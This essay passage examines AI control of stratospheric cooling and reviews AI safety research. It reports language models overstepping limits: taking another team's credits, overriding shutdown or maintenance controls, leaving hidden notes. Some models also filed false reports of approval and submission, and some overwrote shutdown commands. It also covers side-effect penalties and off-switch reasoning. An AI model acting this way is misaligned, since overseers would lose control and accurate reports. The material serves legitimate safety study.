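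The other company, Make Sunsets, has already released sulfur dioxide. It began launching balloons filled with the gas over Mexico and the United States in 2022, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Its founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it." According to DW, the company had reported 213 balloon releases on its website by February 2026. If each balloon had carried a kilogram, together they would have held about one 43-millionth of the amount needed each year to cool the Earth by 1 °C. That is too little to have a meaningful effect on the climate, but the launches show that a small company can begin before any government has decided whether to allow it.

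On a far larger scale, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, suggested in November 2025 that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by making small adjustments to the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He repeated the idea in August 2026. Scientific assessments had already judged sunshades in space too difficult to build. Horton and colleagues regard sulfur injection as the only sunlight-reflection method with a clear path to deployment.

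Much of the difficulty is the sunshade's size. Offsetting 1 °C of warming means blocking about 0.5% of sunlight, which takes roughly 640,000 square kilometres of material between the Sun and the Earth, an area a little smaller than Texas. Split among a million satellites, each would need 0.64 square kilometres, or about 90 football pitches. Satellites in ordinary low orbits would be in the right place less than a third of the time, so the total would be at least three times as large. Using the satellites for AI computing would also conflict with shading the Earth. Computers need constant power, and the best low orbit for that follows the line between day and night, where a satellite is almost always in sunlight but its shadow misses the Earth.

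If anyone built such a constellation, it would give an AI more direct control than a fleet of aircraft would. The computers, their power supply and the sunshades would all be on the same satellites, and there would be no pilots or ground crews who could refuse an order. People would keep some control through launches, because satellites in low orbit wear out and need replacing.

### Loyal to one government

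An AI system that faithfully pursued a government's target would be aligned with its operator, but its actions would affect everyone. A northern government might order the system to cool only the Northern Hemisphere. The cooling would tend to push tropical rain away from the Sahel, and farmers in Niger would lose their harvests even though the system was working as instructed. Making the system more faithful would not prevent this harm, because it would only carry out the same order more accurately.

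Other governments could respond with AI systems loyal to them. A game-theory study from the London School of Economics examines the conflict that might follow if one country used geoengineering without global agreement. The simple feedback controller shows how such a conflict could escalate without anyone intending it.

Suppose country A wants the world to be 1.4 °C cooler and country B wants it to be 0.6 °C cooler. When A's injections reach 9 million tonnes a year, which gives 1 °C of cooling, B starts releasing a short-lived warming gas to counteract them. Each country's controller uses the cautious setting from the earlier example, adjusting its dose by 4 million tonnes, or the equivalent in warming gas, for every 1 °C that the temperature is off its target.

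Cooling stays at 1 °C, halfway between the two targets. Each year A's controller registers an error of 0.4 °C and adds another 1.6 million tonnes to its annual injection, and B's controller cancels the effect. To an outsider, the steady temperature would look like a sensible compromise. After ten years A is injecting 25 million tonnes annually. The world would then cool by roughly another 1.8 °C if B's releases stopped, or warm by about 2.8 °C if A's did.

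Both controllers have done what their governments wanted. Engineers could prevent the escalation by capping the doses, but each government would have to accept that it could not reach its target. If B could not warm the planet, A would reach its target of 1.4 °C, because nobody can remove droplets from the stratosphere.

Governments might avoid this by agreeing on a target first. Kelkar (2026) reports in *Weather sovereignty* that the US and Chinese governments are beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that states and companies are increasingly seeking a strategic advantage while the rules lag behind.

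Researchers tried out such a negotiation in a war game at Queen Mary University of London. The Polish technology site Chip.pl described it in *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi* (2026), drawing on a report in WIRED. Scientists, military officers, former officials and experts on international relations played the US and Chinese governments, technology companies, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples. The three rounds were set in the present, 2027 and 2028.

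In the first round, neither the American nor the Chinese team would accept rules that might restrict its own research or help its rival. News of suspicious research flights then led the players to accuse each other and walk out. Some of the suspicions were false, but the teams left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes. Reports of climate disasters in later rounds hardly changed anyone's position, and the players often ignored what experts told them about the effects of geoengineering. A fictional campaign group with money from the fossil fuel industry claimed to support independent research but made cooperation harder, and the game ended without an agreement.

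One game with a small group of players cannot show how likely real talks are to fail, and the organisers did not set out to measure that. Their project, which the University of Leeds describes in *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies*, received £462,000 from a British government research agency to study decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". The organisers write in a conference abstract, *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), that many war games focus on how players might win or find the best solution, whereas theirs left the outcome open and looked for points where governance might fail. Möller and Young (2026) argue for this kind of research in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*; Young leads the Leeds project.

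The game also suggests how an AI might use persuasion. Players reacted at once to rumours about a rival but barely responded to expert evidence about the climate. An AI would therefore find it hard to persuade governments to agree on a careful programme, but it might need only a few convincing reports of secret flights to start a race. An AI adviser loyal to its government could also start a race by accident, if the government had asked it not to miss any threat and it therefore passed on every suspicion.

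### Which rules apply

No treaty deals specifically with stratospheric injection, and most governments have no rules of their own. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes the more basic lack of an institution through which countries could negotiate a deployment or formally object to one. Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* reports that Switzerland has campaigned unsuccessfully for the United Nations to take this on. In 2026, a non-binding working paper from the UN Environment Programme called solar radiation modification a last resort.

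In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to make sure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies. This decision is the closest thing to a worldwide restriction, but it is only guidance and carries no penalties. The United States, one of the two countries that could act alone, has never joined the convention, so the request does not apply to it.

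The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, has more legal force but covers less. In 2013, the year after Russ George's voyage, its parties adopted an amendment that would forbid ocean fertilisation except for genuine research. The amendment becomes binding only when two thirds of the parties have accepted it, and by 2025 only a handful had, although DW describes commercial fertilisation as already banned. Even if the amendment took effect, it would not apply to sulfur released in the stratosphere.

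The Environmental Modification Convention has been in force since 1978, and its members include the United States and China. It prohibits military or other hostile use of environmental modification to injure another member, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, but expressly permits peaceful use. If an AI dried out the Sahel while keeping the average temperature on target, the treaty would probably not apply, because neither the AI nor the government using it would have had a hostile purpose.

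Space law, which grew partly out of a similar dispute, would govern sunshades in orbit. In 1963 the US Air Force put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union had threatened to destroy the belt. Horton and colleagues explain that the compromise, later part of the Outer Space Treaty, requires states to avoid harmful contamination of space and to consult others before a potentially harmful experiment. The compromise gives other states no veto, and no state has ever formally invoked the duty to consult.

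Bans on solar geoengineering can carry serious penalties, but they apply only within the territory of the government that passes them. Mexico prohibited solar geoengineering over its territory after Make Sunsets' first launches. In the United States, many state legislatures introduced bills to ban or strictly regulate it between 2024 and 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). SRM360 counts proposals in 37 states and at the federal level, and by May 2026 Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana had passed bans. Florida's carries a prison sentence of up to five years. Florida and Louisiana both lie near 30° north, one of the latitudes that modellers favour for injection, but aircraft could inject at the same latitude from Texas or North Africa, and the droplets would still drift over Florida.

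AI law instead regulates the controller. The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its providers must manage risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Like the instructions in Russell's stories, the list covers only what its writers thought of, and it leaves out the climate. An AI that kept a city's power station within safe limits could count as high-risk, but one that dimmed sunlight over the whole continent would not, unless aviation rules or another law covered it.

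An agreement between the United States and China might achieve more than any of these rules. A precedent is the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, agreed by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. France and China refused to sign, but under political pressure, and apparently with American technical help, France announced a switch to underground testing in 1974 and China followed in 1980. Horton and colleagues note that many countries could detect a forbidden test by sampling the air. Thousands of flights a year would be at least as easy to detect. Such an agreement could stop a fleet that nobody had authorised, but inspectors who counted flights would not learn whether people or an AI had chosen the dose.

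## What today's AI systems do when harm lies on the way to a goal

No AI system has run a climate intervention, so evidence about how one might behave must come from smaller tasks. In an early example, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that earned a reward for felling trees in a small simulated world, where trees grew back faster if more were standing. At first the agent was too clumsy to fell trees faster than they grew, so chopping faster always earned more reward. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and once it was skilled enough, it cleared the forest and had almost nothing left to chop.

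An agent that left enough trees standing would have received more reward in the long run, so the reward was not the problem. The agent had learned a rule that worked only while it was unskilled. It also had no concept of a forest. Language models have read a lot about forests and about right and wrong, and some philosophers expect that understanding to fill the gaps in a badly written goal. Researchers have begun to test this by giving language models ordinary tasks in which a forbidden or harmful step would help them succeed.

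### Seven office jobs

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven jobs of the kind a remote office assistant might do. Each model worked on an isolated computer with files, company rules and tools. Every job had an official procedure, and a shortcut that the model had to discover for itself.

| Job | Official procedure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
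| Get a ledger report through an audit | Reconcile the accounts | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve |
| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Scale services and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use a more privileged account |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Release in stages and pause if necessary | Override the maintenance controls |
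| Save a training run from a cost-saving shutdown | Save a copy and request an extension | Disable the cost and shutdown controls |
| Submit analyses before the computer is retired | Request an extension and use the official tool | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Leave hidden notes for later sessions |

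Each model did each job three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the computer's state to see whether the model had taken the shortcut, and the researchers added two cases by hand. The counts in the table are calculated from their published totals and differences.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
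| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with existential stakes added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including 18 in which the rules allowed it. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took it in 17 of 840 runs (2%). When the official procedure could not succeed, they took it in 18% of runs, 15.7 percentage points above the baseline.

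Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and together produced 66.3% of all the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The three jobs involving the cloud budget, the software release and the retiring computer accounted for 85% of the cases.

### What the blocked procedure says about motive

Blocking the official procedure should have made little difference if models took shortcuts at random or because they hadn't noticed the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the records of all 86 cases and judged that in 83 the model was using the shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had already opened the rules or another document that set the limits. In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, models likewise took it 17 times when it helped and once when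 it didn't.

The earlier formula for the gain from resisting shutdown, pV − c, fits this pattern if p is the chance of failing the job without the shortcut. With the official procedure available, models completed 98.9% of jobs, so p was close to zero. Calling the job critical raises V, but pV stays small when p is that low, and the number of shortcuts stayed at four. Blocking the procedure raises p to 1. None of the eight conditions combined a blocked procedure with critical stakes, which would be a sharper test.

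The models were trying to finish a job that a user had given them, and these results do not show that they had goals of their own. A model that had only learned in training to finish whatever it starts would produce the same results. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. But a system can cause the kind of harm at issue here without having a goal of its own. For example, a climate controller could break a rule because it could not otherwise meet the temperature limit its governments had set.

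In most blocked runs, the model accepted failure. In the cloud budget job, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and left the work unfinished, but GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck cut this to 4.

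Some of the final reports are more worrying than the shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", and in another job it presented an analysis as submitted when the official submission had not gone through. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat these statements as proof of deliberate deception. A false report would delay correction whatever its cause, and the supervisors of a cooling programme would depend heavily on the controller's reports.

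### What it costs to spare an animal

The office rules named the forbidden step. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) used a farming game that came closer to Russell's ocean story, in which the designers never mentioned oxygen. Nine language models each drove a crew of two tractors harvesting corn. Nine farm animals and nine wild ones wandered across the pasture, and the goal didn't mention them.

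An autopilot steered the tractor. When something blocked the way, it stopped and let the model choose whether to drive over the obstacle, swerve around it, or leave the pasture. Driving over an animal carried no penalty. Swerving usually used 2 extra units of fuel, about 1% of a tank, and in roughly a fifth of cases it used no extra fuel. No tractor ever ran out of fuel, so the models could easily have avoided every animal. Hitting a rock used up 10 units and damaged the tractor. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and the penalties.

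Each model played 30 shifts with a briefing that listed its morality as one of three things the crew would be scored on, without saying what counted as moral, and another 30 with a briefing that left morality out. The table shows how often each model drove over what was in front of it.

| Model | Animals, morality in briefing | Hay bales, morality in briefing | Animals, no mention of morality |
|---|---|---|---|
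| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | Not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

The hay bales show that most models were not just being cautious. DeepSeek V3.1 flattened 92% of the bales but only 2.4% of the animals, so it was giving something up specifically to avoid killing. A model could also spare animals and still harvest well. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested more of its own corn than any other model and killed three animals in 712 encounters.

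The last column is disturbing because the models plainly knew that killing animals is bad. When the briefing included morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would spend the fuel. When the briefing left morality out, it called the same pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". GPT-4o only had to express an opinion when Thorstad asked it about giving everyone tumours. In HarvestBench, the models had to give something up, and their moral knowledge affected what they did only when the briefing made morality count.

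The briefing told models to act as though the shift were real, but a model that recognised it as fictional had little reason to use fuel to spare a simulated pig. In one run, DeepSeek V3.1 wrote that "it's a game, and the goal is to deliver crops". This could explain much of the last column. It explains the differences between models less convincingly, because remarks about games or simulations did not predict which models spared animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it would treat the simulated livestock with respect, but it ran over more than a third of them.

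Adding to the briefing four bullet points about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%, though none of the bullet points mentioned animals. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that operating instructions lead a model to respond as a machine operator instead of as a moral agent. A real climate controller would have hundreds of pages of such instructions.

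For at least some models, the kill rate also rose with the amount of fuel needed to swerve. Claude Sonnet 5's rate went from 17% to 39% as that amount rose from 1 unit to 8. Switching off the step-by-step reasoning that many models do before answering raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5% to 94%. A developer might switch off this reasoning to make a controller cheaper or faster.

Two further results bear on damage to ecosystems. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think this may be partly because farm animals are worth money to somebody. Every model also stole corn from a neighbour's field. Mentioning morality in the briefing greatly reduced the killing but had no clear effect on the theft. The autopilot had stopped at each animal and prompted the model to choose, while the neighbour's corn was only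 listed among the places to drive to.

A climate controller would rarely get a prompt like this, asking before each injection whether to disrupt the monsoon. It would choose among doses, as the models chose among cornfields, and would have to work out for itself which doses would cause harm.

### Keeping a number steady

A climate controller has to keep a quantity near a target, unlike the tractor crews, which were supposed to gather as much as they could. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simple tasks of this kind, such as keeping a simulated need satisfied without overshooting. The models often did well at first, but in some long runs they later began to increase one quantity without limit, neglecting the target and their other objectives. In other runs they performed well to the end.

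The tasks were much simpler than managing a climate, and a language model would be an odd choice for a job that a proportional–integral controller does reliably. The result matters more for a language model that supervises such a controller for many years, because a short trial might end before the problem appeared.

### Orders to shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported what looked like direct evidence that AI systems resist being stopped. Its researchers gave models maths problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Some models overwrote the shutdown command and kept working, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

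Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). A model might waver between two desserts if it is told to recommend one but also informed that the other is better, and nobody would consider this a threat to humanity.

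This is a good reason not to read the experiment as evidence of an urge to survive. It is less reassuring about climate programmes, because governments could easily tell a controller to keep the temperature below the limit while reserving the right to switch it off. A controller that resolved the conflict in favour of the temperature would keep the aircraft flying even if it had no such urge.

Governments should state the priority, since doing so takes almost no effort. They would still have to foresee the conflict, and models do not always follow clear rules. In the office jobs, models took a clearly forbidden shortcut in nearly a fifth of the runs where the official procedure could not succeed.

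### Apes, actors and control conditions

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were excited by anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

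Some researchers argue that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, rest on unclear theory, and exaggerate their results. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model.

The critique appeared before both 2026 benchmarks, which address much of it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one factor at a time, and both teams used programs to score what models did. HarvestBench also uses rocks as a control for clumsiness. But it refers to mercy and conscious choices, the sort of language Summerfield and colleagues warn against, and its results would be just as useful without it.

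Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster on stage without being likely to rob anyone. This is a strong objection to inferring a model's real values from a fictional scenario, but it is less reassuring when the model controls equipment. If a briefing full of operating instructions leads a model to play a machine operator who ignores animals, real animals in front of a real tractor would be in danger, whatever the model would do in another role. It therefore matters which role a working system will adopt, and HarvestBench suggests that a few sentences can change that role.

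Both teams looked for signs that models had recognised a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, though a model might recognise a test without saying so in writing. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that it was being evaluated, its kill rate fell from 19% to 10%. Models may therefore behave somewhat better in tests than in real use.

### From office jobs to the atmosphere

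An unauthorised budget transfer takes seconds and an accountant can reverse it, but nobody has tested how a model behaves when the shortcut would harm millions of people. The difference between the results for animals and hay bales is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that models hold back more when the harm is worse. However, those models knew exactly what the harm was, while the side effects of a cooling programme might take decades to become clear.

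The system setting the doses might not be a language model. Quan and colleagues trained their climate controller by trial and reward, which makes it more like the tree-felling agent than GPT-5.5. Such a controller would have no moral knowledge that a briefing could bring out. The language model tests are more relevant to an AI that advises ministers, writes reports or manages the fleet.

Low rates can still matter if a system acts often enough. If a controller makes one important decision a year, with a 2% chance each time of taking a forbidden shortcut, it has a 64% chance of taking at least one in 50 years. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each completed 168 runs without a single case, but that does not rule out a low rate. A model with a true rate of 1.8% would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same.

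Many copies of an AI system do not necessarily turn small harms into a large one. If companies ran a million office jobs a day and one in 10,000 went wrong in this way, there would be 100 improper transfers or overrides daily. That would be a serious nuisance, but accountants and engineers could repair most of the damage. The danger is greater when many copies make the same mistake at once. Suppose three AI reviewers must approve each injection dose, and each wrongly approves 2% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three will approve about eight bad doses in a million. If they are copies of one model and always fail in the same situations, all three will approve about 20,000 in a million.

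The office tests measured only the rate for a single model working alone, which is a poor guide to a system of many models.

### How experts rank the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used a three-round *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. One of the risks was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes in this risk any AI that behaves unethically or works against what people want, especially those who built it or use it.

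The experts put the chance that AI systems pursuing misaligned goals would lead to catastrophe at about 17% if governments and companies took no further precautions, and at 9% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. They did not rank this risk among the five most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Yet they gave false information a lower chance of leading to catastrophe without further precautions, 12.8%. The ranking used average severity across all outcomes, so a risk with a higher chance of the worst outcome could still rank lower.

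These figures are easy to misread because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. The categories also overlap, because the experts' definition of dangerous capabilities included harm from misaligned systems. None of the 24 risks was specifically about climate interventions, and the environmental harm category mainly covered the energy and materials that AI consumes.

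The percentages are also better evidence of how worried specialists are than of what will happen. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only risks within their own field. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although those used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

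One of the experts expected that many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as raising profits or managing a power grid, would cause many smaller harms before any single superintelligence caused a huge one. The experiments so far fit that prediction better than they fit Russell's stories. The models that broke rules were mostly trying to finish an ordinary job, and the damage they could do depended on what their operators had connected them to.

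## Ways to keep a goal-directed system from doing large-scale damage

Operators can reduce the damage from a badly chosen goal by restricting what an AI system controls. Designers can also change the system itself, for instance by penalising it for disturbing things outside its task or by making it optimise its score less aggressively. Researchers have tried most of these ideas only in small simulated worlds. Nearly all of them would be hard to apply to a climate programme, because its task is to change the whole planet.

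### Penalising changes to the world

An *impact measure* is a penalty, added to an objective, for changing the world more than the task requires. It is appealing because designers don't have to list everything that matters. The box-moving robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would lose points for breaking a vase in its path even if its designers hadn't thought about vases.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty based on *relative reachability*, the average amount by which a system has made other states harder to reach than they would have been from a baseline. The baseline could be the state that would have followed if the system had done nothing. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states, so the penalty is larger. Some earlier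 methods checked only whether the system could get back to the baseline, so they gave the same penalty for one vase as for a hundred.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, designers give the system a set of extra goals, and it loses points for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

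score = task reward − λ × (sum of changes ÷ scale)

change for goal i = |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ(action) is the most reward the system could collect for extra goal i after taking the action. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The scale, usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(doing nothing), stops the result from depending on the units of the extra goals.

The extra goals can be random. In one small grid world, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. A stuck crate makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an action that interferes with the goal the designers forgot will usually interfere with some of the random ones too.

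The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, mainly to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent about to be shut down will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling its off switch greatly increases its ability to reach almost all of them. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that increase. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent that planned nine steps ahead did not disable its off switch. A version that compared the effects of its actions only one step ahead did, because most of the effect of disabling the switch came later. A climate controller would have to look decades ahead to count slow changes in rainfall, so the accuracy of its climate model would limit the accuracy of its penalty.

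### When the task is to change the planet

Designers also have to choose the weight λ. In the grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never finished the task. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

That advice can fail for a climate controller. Suppose doing a task carefully earns 10 points, doing it carelessly earns 12, and carelessness adds 4 units of change to the world. Moving a box carefully changes the world by 1 unit, while cooling the planet carefully changes it by 40, because temperature affects farming, disease, shipping and much else.

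| Penalty weight | Box-moving robot | Climate controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Careless | Careless |
| 0.3 | Careless | Does nothing |
| 1 | Careful | Does nothing |
| 5 | Careful | Does nothing |
| 20 | Does nothing | Does nothing |

As designers lower the penalty's weight from 20, the first work the robot does is careful. The controller instead switches directly from doing nothing to the careless programme at a weight of about 0.27, and no weight makes it choose the careful one. The penalty applies equally to the requested cooling and the unwanted damage, and here the cooling is ten times larger than the damage.

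Designers could instead choose extra goals that depend little on temperature, such as keeping the ozone layer intact. The intended cooling would then add little to the penalty, and some weights would again favour the careful programme. But the designers would have to name what they wanted to protect, which the random goals were supposed to make unnecessary. A list of protected goals is still better than a list of forbidden actions, because it covers causes of harm that the designers haven't thought of. If the protected goals include "grow millet in Niger", anything the controller expects to affect the millet will add to the penalty.

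### What counts as doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in grid worlds with conveyor belts. The simplest is the state of the world when the system starts work. With that baseline, agents took a plate of sushi off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. A climate controller with the same baseline would have a reason to interfere with anything else that altered the climate, including people planting forests.

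Another baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never acted. One agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, warming would have continued without the climate controller. If the controller earned its reward for reaching a temperature limit by a certain date, it could then reduce its penalty by undoing the cooling. The quickest way is to stop the flights, which would cause a termination shock.

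The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the system is penalized for each change only once. Combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, it avoided both the sushi and the vase problems. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be disastrous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so an AI driver would lose no points for spilling it.

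Once a cooling programme masks a lot of warming, stopping it becomes a poor baseline for measuring a controller's impact. If a sudden stop would ruin a region's harvest, the controller would face no penalty for ruining that harvest in some other way. A penalty that also counts gains would penalise the controller every year for keeping the flights going. Governments could avoid both problems by defining "doing nothing" as repeating the last dose they approved. Krakovna and colleagues think safe baselines are hard to define for tasks in general, but a single programme needs only one.

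### Leaving the decision to people

Stuart Russell's alternative is to stop giving machines fixed goals. According to Quanta Magazine, he wants a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them from what people do. In an interview for *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell said that what people ask for is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth." Such a machine would treat both an order to keep the temperature below a limit and a failed harvest as evidence of what the governments wanted.

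Such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or show the plan to a human who will either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

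- Acting is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting an informed human decide is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always judges correctly, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks its plan could turn out well or badly.

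The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table uses the same payoffs, and its last column shows how often the human could choose wrongly, about good and bad plans alike, before the robot would do better by not asking.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
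| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An AI system should sometimes not defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Officials judging a cooling programme would be more reliable than a toddler, but they could easily be wrong about the monsoon more than one time in fifty. A controller that was 99% sure of its plan would then have a reason to bypass them. Bypassing them would be good for everyone if the controller's confidence were justified, but disastrous if its climate model were wrong in a way that only the officials had noticed.

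Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A controller adjusting 73 bands of latitude would have a great many possible actions.

The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide. The model includes only one human, whereas a northern government and farmers in the Sahel may want different climates. Quanta adds that people's preferences change, that their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, and that a very uncertain machine might wait forever for instructions.

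The proof's most serious limitation is that it assumes a robot that already wants what is best for the human. It explains why such a robot would accept correction, but not how to train one.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Marklund and colleagues showed that limited optimisation of a flawed goal can do better than none. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one way to limit optimisation, called *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those human engineers might suggest, each weighted by how likely the engineers are to suggest it. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top 10%, or some other top fraction.

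This makes any one plan at most ten times as likely as it was among the engineers, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the system copied them. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the engineers' plans would wreck the monsoon, that this plan happens to get the highest score, and that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average score | Chance of the bad plan in one choice | Chance in 50 yearly choices |
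|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the engineers | 50 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Pick from the top 10% | 95 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Pick from the top 1% | 99.5 | 1% | 39% |
| Take the best plan | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Picking from the top 10% lowers the score by only 5 points and makes the disaster a thousand times less likely in a single choice. The last column shows why Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly when they choose repeatedly. A controller could instead choose a whole 50-year programme at once, but nobody has ever run one, so there are no ordinary programmes to start from. Engineers could supply simulated strategies, but the protection would then depend on how few of those were dangerous.

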